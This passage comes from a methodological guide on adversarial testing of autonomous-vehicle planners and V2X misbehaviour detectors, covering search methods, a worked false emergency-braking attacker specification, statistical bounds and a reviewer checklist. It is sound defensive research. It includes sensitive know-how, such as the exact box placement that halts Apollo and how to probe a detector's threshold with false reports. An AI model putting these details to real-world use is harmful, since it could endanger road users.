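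*D4+* (2025) lets the attacker choose any pattern of acceleration and braking, whereas an earlier version of the method limited it to a fixed set of manoeuvres. This freedom allowed the search to find hostile manoeuvres that the earlier version had missed. The new version uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide what to try next.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

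Wan and colleagues looked for needless stops. Their attacker can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car. A car should stop for a box in the middle of its lane, so the researchers wrote "planning invariants", which define what a planner ought to ignore. Boxes and bicycles must be completely outside the lanes the car will use, and people and vehicles must show no intention of entering those lanes. If the search places a box in the lane, the program moves it to the nearest permitted position.

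One flaw in Apollo comes down to simple arithmetic. The planner keeps 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object beside the lane. If a city lane is 2.7 metres wide and a box touches the outside of each lane line, the planner calculates the free width as:

> 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 m

The car's software assumes that the car is 2.11 metres wide, so with both boxes in place it treats the empty lane as blocked and stops permanently. With only one box, the free width is 2.3 metres and the car drives on. The second box has no visible effect until it is within 21 cm of its lane line, so a search based only on whether the car drives or stops could not detect that moving the box closer was helping. The search program, PlanFuzz, can detect this because it reads the free width from the code, and that width shrinks as the box moves closer.

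PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. In one case, two bicycles parked beside a four-way stop made Apollo wait forever for them to go first. In another, a car following closely behind prevented Apollo from changing lanes.

Only one of the nine was probably a programming mistake. The others came from cautious settings or rules, and relaxing these to prevent the attack might also make collisions more likely. All three planners used hand-written rules, so an attacker can cause a needless stop without fooling a learned model. Finding the attack this way requires the source code, but anyone who has read the published result can carry it out with only two boxes.

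### Searching for natural accidents

Safety engineers use the same loop to find rare accidents that could happen without an attacker. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. An extension finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help a manufacturer compare two versions of its software.

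Koren and colleagues adapted the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It receives these rewards:

> collision: 0
>
> run ends without a collision: −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian
>
> any other step: −log(1 + *M*)

*M* measures how far the movements and sensor errors are from their expected values. The best result is therefore a collision that involves only ordinary behaviour.

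This reward is unsuitable for modelling a malicious attacker. A sudden movement that occurs naturally once in ten million crossings hardly affects accident statistics, but an attacker can make it on the first try. To model an attacker, an experimenter should replace the penalty for unusual behaviour with limits on what a person can do and, if the attacker wants to avoid blame, on what would look suspicious. The experimenter must also remove the sensor errors, unless the attacker can cause them.

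Even for natural accidents, the most likely collision may not be useful. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures found with the original reward, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for finding failures that differed from earlier ones.

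| Failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car does not brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In a separate test with one car and one pedestrian, the researchers rewarded the search only for collisions in which the car had broken a set of formal driving rules. In most of the resulting collisions, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

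STRIVE uses a model trained on recorded traffic to keep behaviour realistic. Its score penalises movements to which the model assigns low probability. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that used simple vehicle physics instead of the traffic model, in scenes where both methods caused a collision.

| | Vehicle physics only | Learned traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the car that causes the collision | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
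| That car leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| The program finds a way to avoid the collision | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The learned model thus produced smoother driving and more collisions that a better planner could have avoided. But the penalty for unrealistic driving is weakest for the most important car in the scene, the one about to cause the collision. It was weakened there because the recorded traffic contains no collisions, and a strong penalty made them hard to produce.

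The researchers also used the difficult scenes to improve a simple rule-based planner. Its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in difficult scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. At these rates, the change reduces total collisions only if more than about 7.5% of scenes are difficult. Adding a separate mode for dangerous situations brought the rates to 54.3% and 4.6%, which kept most of the improvement in difficult scenes without increasing collisions in ordinary ones.

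### Learned attackers and language models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, only the detector learns, while the attacker follows a method the researchers designed. Adversarial reinforcement learning usually means training both sides against each other. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies it to navigation apps, where false traffic data can send drivers onto worse routes. It cites earlier work by Eghtesad and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to find the worst damage such false data could do. The same approach could test a V2X detector if the simulator enforced limits on message fields, sending rates and identities.

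Alnaser and colleagues use scenarios that push a car towards unsafe behaviour. They propose a neural network to choose the starting scene, after which the car's responses guide how the scenario continues. They compared two controllers that use messages from the car ahead to follow it. The one designed to detect false data was better at keeping a safe distance and staying below the speed limit.

Language models can propose attacks too. *LLM-attacker* (2025) uses them to help generate hostile driving scenes in a closed loop, and Wu and colleagues generate scenes in which V2X communication fails. *Exploring Traffic Simulation and Cybersecurity Strategies Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models for almost the whole experiment. One agent writes a simulation of five connected cars on a 5 km road, and the system then produces an attack, a defence and a way to evaluate them, mainly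 by travel time.

Each simulated car calculates an acceleration for every car ahead of it and uses the lowest, so one false report of a slow car could delay everyone behind it. The measured delay depends heavily on this rule, and real cars may combine messages differently. Language models wrote the simulator, the attack and the evaluation, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three. A person could check for this by running an attack whose effect is easy to calculate by hand.

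### When attacker and defender respond to each other

A search against a fixed detector finds the best attack on that detector, but the defender can then change the detector. Game theory models the attacker's and defender's choices together. Suppose a receiver has time to run only one check on each sender, either the speed check, which is better against jumping positions, or a long-term check, which is better against drifting ones. The table gives invented, illustrative figures for the average delay, in seconds, that an attacker causes with each attempt.

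| | Speed check | Long-term check |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping position | 2 | 8 |
| Drifting position | 6 | 4 |

If an experimenter tested only the jumping attack, the speed check would look best, with a delay of 2 seconds. An attacker who knew about the check would switch to drifting and cause a delay of 6 seconds. The defender would then prefer the long-term check, the attacker would go back to jumping, and the defender would return to the speed check. Two learning algorithms trained against each other can repeat this cycle, so researchers should also test the final detector against earlier attackers.

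The defender can do better by choosing at random. If the receiver uses the speed check with probability *q*, the expected delays are:

> jumping: 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q*
>
> drifting: 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q*

They are equal, at 5 seconds, when *q* = 0.5. Even an attacker who knows the probabilities cannot cause more than 5 seconds on average, compared with 6 if the receiver always uses the speed check. The attacker can guarantee the same 5 seconds by jumping a quarter of the time and drifting otherwise. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own choice, which is called an equilibrium. VehiGAN's random choice of detectors follows a similar idea.

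The answer depends on the numbers in the table, which are hard to estimate for real traffic. The model also assumes that the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, but a speedster who wants an empty lane may not care about delaying others, and a defender also has to worry about false alarms. Separate payoffs for each side would represent this better, but the experimenter would have to estimate twice as many numbers.

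### Failed searches and simulator errors

A search may find nothing because it is weak. Wan and colleagues gave a general-purpose tool for generating test inputs the same starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had found the nine flaws. The general-purpose tool found none of them in ten 24-hour runs on each scene. Someone who had used only that tool might have concluded that the planners were safe. PlanFuzz's developers acknowledge that it can also miss flaws if the search gets stuck or if a flaw needs a road layout that is missing from the starting scenes.

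In 1,000 tests, Song and colleagues never made Autoware enter a restricted area, such as a one-way street. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3% for the same search. They explain that Autoware plans its route before departure and changes it only when it receives a new destination. This explanation is stronger evidence than the count because such planning would hinder other search methods too.

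Alnaser and colleagues try to cover more situations by grouping equivalent scenarios. If the car passes one test in a group, they expect it to pass the others. This is risky when small differences matter, because the car could pass one test and fail an almost identical one. Small differences did matter for the driving manoeuvres, where errors of at most 5% in the commands made about three quarters of the attempts fail.

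Researchers deal with these problems by starting from many scenes, repeating each search and comparing it with random attempts. They can also put a known flaw into the software and check whether the search finds it. A report of a failed search should at least state the limits, the starting scenes and the number of simulation runs.

A strong search may instead find a failure that exists only in the simulator. Song and colleagues had to prevent one such error in their own method. Rewinding the simulation by a single step could leave camera images from the discarded attempt in the driving software's memory, making the car react to things that had not happened. They therefore restarted the scene each time and replayed all the earlier commands, which was much slower. They also replayed one example of each of the 28 manoeuvres in 14 kinds of weather, and four of the 28 did not work in any of these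 replays.

STRIVE runs a second search for a path the victim could have taken to avoid the collision, and discards the scene if it finds none. This removes unavoidable collisions, but the escape path comes from the same traffic model as the attack, so the search would not reveal an error in that model.

Evidence from outside the simulator is more convincing. Wan and colleagues marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and recorded the scene with a lidar on a real car. Autoware detected both objects and decided to stop in every frame of the recording. A person drove the car for safety, so the planner did not control the brakes and the test confirmed only its decision.

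## A complete attacker specification, worked through and checked

Three vehicles drive in the same motorway lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The attacker's car is in front, a lorry without a V2X radio follows 45 metres behind it, and the victim follows the lorry. The attacker reports emergency braking but drives on at the same speed. The victim's learned misbehaviour detector checks the report together with the sender's last ten status messages. If the detector accepts the report, the victim brakes automatically at 5 m/s² for two seconds.

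The lorry hides the attacker's car from the victim's driver and radar, so neither can detect that the report is false. The victim could ignore every sender its radar can't detect, but it would then lose the main benefit of the warning, which is to alert the driver to braking that is hidden from view.

### The specification

The table describes the strongest attacker in the experiment. Values marked with a dagger (†) are illustrative, as are the speeds, distances and braking response in the scene above.

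| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Everything in the victim from its radio to its brakes, with signature checks, detector and radar switched on | A real attacker would have to get past all of it |
| Access | The owner of one enrolled car has replaced its message software but cannot extract the keys | The protected chip signs whatever the software passes to it |
| Goal | The victim brakes for no reason | The braking happens behind the attacker, who is in little danger |
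| Main measure | Share of runs in which the victim, 3 seconds† after the first false report, is at least 5 m/s† slower than in the same run without the attack | The comparison leaves out braking that would have happened anyway |
| Controlled fields | Every field in the attacker's own status and hazard messages | Replaced software can write any field |
| Amount | Reported braking of 4 to 8 m/s²†, with position and speed to match | Weaker braking triggers no warning, and much harder braking looks implausible |
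| Duration | 3 seconds† | At 8 m/s², the reported car would overlap the lorry after 3.4 seconds |
| Sending rate | 5 status messages a second at steady speed, 10 when reporting braking of 5 m/s² or more | A detector could notice a rate that does not fit the reported movement |
| Attackers and identities | One car, one certificate | The chip uses only one certificate at a time† |
| Knowledge | An exact copy of the detector, including its threshold, and the victim's braking rule | Many cars run the same software, so one person could extract and publish it |
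| Adaptation | The attacker tries up to 10,000† false message sequences on the copy before setting out | Offline tests are cheap and nobody notices them |
| Ruled out | Stolen keys, extra cars, jamming, false satellite signals, poisoned training data and tampering with the victim | Each needs different access or equipment, and therefore a separate test |

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends labelling every simulation parameter as measured, estimated or assumed, because readers may otherwise think that someone measured them all. Here the sending rates follow from the European rules for status messages. The lower limit on braking comes from Andrade Salazar and colleagues, who give 3.92 m/s² as the North American trigger for a warning. Most of the other numbers are assumptions.

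Giving the attacker a copy of the detector follows standard advice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the minimum is an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

Even if a manufacturer keeps the threshold secret, an attacker can probably work it out from queries. Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out in this way, so the threshold probably doesn't qualify. An attacker could buy a car of the victim's type, send it false reports on a private road and see whether it brakes. If the detector accepts reported braking up to some limit between 4 and 8 m/s², the attacker could find that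 limit to within 0.1 m/s² in six trials by halving the range each time.

The table's entries must also match the attack the experimenter runs. The two false emergency-braking attacks in the VASP simulator by Ansari and colleagues both use a ghost vehicle, which drives on after the reported braking in one attack and stops in the other. The attacker's own car keeps sending genuine messages, so the ghost needs a second identity. An experimenter who used either attack unchanged would be testing a different attacker from the one in the table.

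### From the table to an experiment

The experiment compares two situations without an attack and three attackers of increasing strength.

| Condition | What the car in front sends | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | True messages | – |
| Genuine emergency | True messages while the car really brakes hard | – |
| Weak attacker | A false hazard message, with true status messages | The message format |
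| Medium attacker | Also a false speed and acceleration, but the true position | The detector's input features and similar training data |
| Strong attacker | False values in every relevant field, all consistent | An exact copy of the detector |

The experiment needs the genuine emergency because a detector that rejected every report would stop all three attackers but make the warning useless. The experimenter should also fix the detector's threshold, using separate data, before starting the attack runs.

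The medium attacker knows about as much as the "black-box" attacker in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*. The strong attacker has both more knowledge and more control over the messages than the medium attacker, so a difference in their success would not show whether knowledge or control mattered. Adding a condition with an attacker who controls every field but has never seen the detector can separate the two effects.

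Each attacker also needs some runs with the detector switched off. If the victim still does not brake, something else is stopping the attack, perhaps lost messages or a mistake in the simulator. The experimenter can locate the problem by recording whether the attacker sent the false report, whether the victim received and accepted it, and whether the victim then slowed down. Gaber and colleagues similarly counted the messages that an attack had changed, not just the vehicles assigned to attack, and matched every received message to a transmission.

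Their framework would be a reasonable starting point because it already includes false emergency-braking messages and vehicles that react to them. The published runs had message signatures and the simulator's safe-speed check turned off, so the experimenter would have to turn both on and add the detector.

### Seeds, ranges and outcomes

Each seed fixes the surrounding traffic, the drivers and the radio conditions, and every experimental condition uses the same set of seeds. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, explains that if the whole simulator draws from one stream of random numbers, two versions of a simulation with the same seed diverge as soon as one uses more numbers than the other. For example, an attacker's extra message could use up a number that would otherwise have set a driver's speed. Separate streams for traffic, radio and attacker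 prevent this. To test the separation, the experimenter can make all vehicles ignore the false messages, and the traffic should then match the baseline exactly.

The experimenter might test reported braking of 4, 6 and 8 m/s² and let each seed draw the other conditions from a range, such as 10 to 30 vehicles per kilometre of lane and 12 to 50 metres between the victim and the car behind. These ranges are illustrative. The outcomes cover three levels:

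- Model: the share of false reports that the detector accepts and the share of genuine ones that it rejects.
- Vehicle: the main measure from the specification, and how much speed the victim loses.
- Traffic: collisions, the shortest time to collision between the victim and the car behind, and the average delay.

A traffic outcome can depend heavily on an assumption. Suppose the driver behind the victim keeps a gap of only 12.5 metres and copies the victim's braking after a short delay. The victim slows by 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by:

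> reaction time × loss of speed = 1 s × 10 m/s = 10 m

With a reaction time of one second, the cars miss each other by 2.5 metres. With 1.5 seconds, they would need 15 metres, which is more than the gap between them, so they collide. Both reaction times are plausible, so an experimenter who tested only one would report that the attack causes crashes or that it does not, depending on which one they chose. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends varying the assumed parameters and, if the conclusion reverses within a plausible range, reporting that as the finding.

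### The strong attacker should succeed

The detector in this example uses only messages as input, and the strong attacker can write anything in them. This attacker could record the messages from a genuine emergency stop, adjust the positions and times, and send the same pattern, which the detector could not distinguish from a genuine report. Before the first run, the experimenter can therefore expect a detector that accepts 95% of genuine emergency reports to accept about 95% of good copies.

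If the strong attacker never succeeds in 300 runs, the experimenter should suspect a mistake, such as a faulty search or a detector that has learned to recognise a quirk of the simulated attack.

To stop this attacker, the victim needs evidence from outside the attacker's messages. If the car in front had really braked, the lorry would probably brake too, and the victim's radar would detect that. But at this speed, the victim would travel 25 metres while waiting one second for the lorry to react. The experiment could test whether the protection is worth that delay by including genuine emergencies with and without the wait.

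### How many runs a claim needs

The weak attacker is easier to stop because the hazard message reports hard braking while the status messages show a steady speed. Even if this attacker never succeeds in the experiment, its true success rate could be above zero, because an attack that works once in 200 attempts will often fail 100 times in a row.

If the attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that it fails in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

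> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A claim that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 runs (exactly 299). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, gives a version of the calculation for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the same claim needs 459 runs.

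If one attack in 300 runs succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and getting it below 1% would take 473 runs in total with no second success. The experimenter should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the bound unreliable.

Each of the 30 runs counts as one observation, even though it contains ten false reports. The reports in a run share the same drivers, traffic and radio conditions, so if the first fails, the other nine may fail for the same reason. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of counting them as 300 runs pseudoreplication, and recommends summarising each run by one number before calculating any statistics. Here that number is 1 if the victim braked needlessly at least once and 0 otherwise.

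The experimenter also needs a rule for handling failed runs. If the simulator stops working in 12 of the 300 runs, only 288 remain and the bound rises to 1.04%. Krishnamachari recommends writing down the exclusion criteria before seeing any results and reporting the number of runs excluded. For this claim, the experimenter should also exclude runs in which the victim never received the false report, because the detector had no false report to check.

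The 3/*n* rule does not apply to outcomes such as delay. For these, Krishnamachari suggests a small pilot with about ten seeds, followed by this estimate:

> number of paired runs ≈ 8 × (spread of the differences / smallest difference that matters)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the difference between each attack run and its baseline. If it is 5 seconds and the experimenter cares about an added delay of 2 seconds, the formula gives 50 pairs, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting that delay at the usual 5% significance level.

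### Why the bound covers only the attackers tested

The 300 runs vary the traffic but not the attacker's method. Suppose one message sequence in 10,000 always fools the detector and the experimenter's search misses it. The attack could fail in all 300 runs, giving a calculated upper bound of 1% on its success rate, but an attacker who found that sequence would succeed every time.

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The problem is worse in security because an attacker, unlike a side effect, deliberately looks for untested weaknesses.

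Adding random runs is a poor substitute for a better search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion attempts. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker might be able to cause it deliberately.

They suggest several checks on the search itself. In this experiment, the experimenter could double the number of sequences from 10,000 to 20,000. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original search was too short. Loosening the limits on the messages should never lower the success rate, because every earlier attack is still possible. It would also be useful to compare the search with random attempts and to plant a known flaw in the detector.

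Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks case by case. Suppose one false sequence works in 10% of the runs and another works in a different 10%. Reporting them separately would show a 10% success rate for each, but an attacker who can tell which one suits the situation would succeed in 20% of the runs.

If all 300 runs use the same trained detector, the bound holds only for that detector. A new version, trained on more data or with a different seed, might accept reports that the old one rejected, so a manufacturer that updates the detector would have to repeat the test.

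### Reporting the result

Other researchers can repeat the experiment only if they know how the simulator was set up. *Toward Reproducibility and Comparability of IVC Simulation Studies*, by Joerer, Sommer and Dressler, reviews 116 simulations of communication between vehicles from 2009 to 2011. It recommends describing the network simulator, the model of how radio waves spread, the rules for sharing the radio channel, the traffic model and the road scenario. The review did not check whether studies described the radio wave model, but only about a third described all of the other four. About a quarter of the motorway studies reported little more than that they had simulated a motorway.

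Those figures are old, but *sumoITScontrol* (Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2026) reports that many traffic control studies still rely on a single run.

Krishnamachari also recommends a written statement of what the simulator leaves out. For the motorway experiment, it might mention that the drivers never look past the lorry by changing lanes, and that the road is always dry. With invented results, the main finding could read:

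In 300 simulated runs, an attacker who falsified only the hazard message never made the victim brake (the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%). An attacker who also sent matching status messages succeeded in 283 runs. The experiment did not cover stolen keys, jamming or several attackers.

A summary that said only "the detector blocks more than 99% of false emergency-braking reports" would use the same data but mislead the reader.

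### A reviewer's checklist

| Fault | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal measured at the wrong level | The conclusion is about crashes, but the results count only missed messages | Closed-loop results for vehicles and traffic |
| Attacker unaware of the defence | The attacks come unchanged from a dataset older than the detector | An attack designed against this detector |
| Defence switched off | The settings show disabled signatures, radar or safe-speed checks | The same runs with them switched on |
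| Conclusion wider than the attacker tested | The abstract mentions "insider attacks", but the attacker changes one field | A narrower claim or more attackers |
| Weak search | Random values work as well as the search, or looser limits lower its success | Success rates for several limits and search lengths |
| Detector that rejects too much | The test includes no genuine emergencies | The share of genuine warnings accepted |
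| Messages counted as runs | There are thousands of samples but only one seed | One result per seed |
| Attack that never reached the victim | The paper does not count the false messages received | Counts from sending to braking |
| Assumptions that look like measurements | The parameter table gives no sources | Labels, and results for other plausible values |

Some of these signs can have a good explanation. For example, Gaber and colleagues list message security as disabled, but they aimed to show that the framework works, not to test a defence.

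Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own, longer checklist mechanically, because an ineffective defence could still satisfy every item. For a detector that sees only messages, a reviewer with time to request one more test could ask for the copied emergency stop. This attack needs no search and no knowledge of the model, and it should succeed about as often as the detector accepts genuine warnings.
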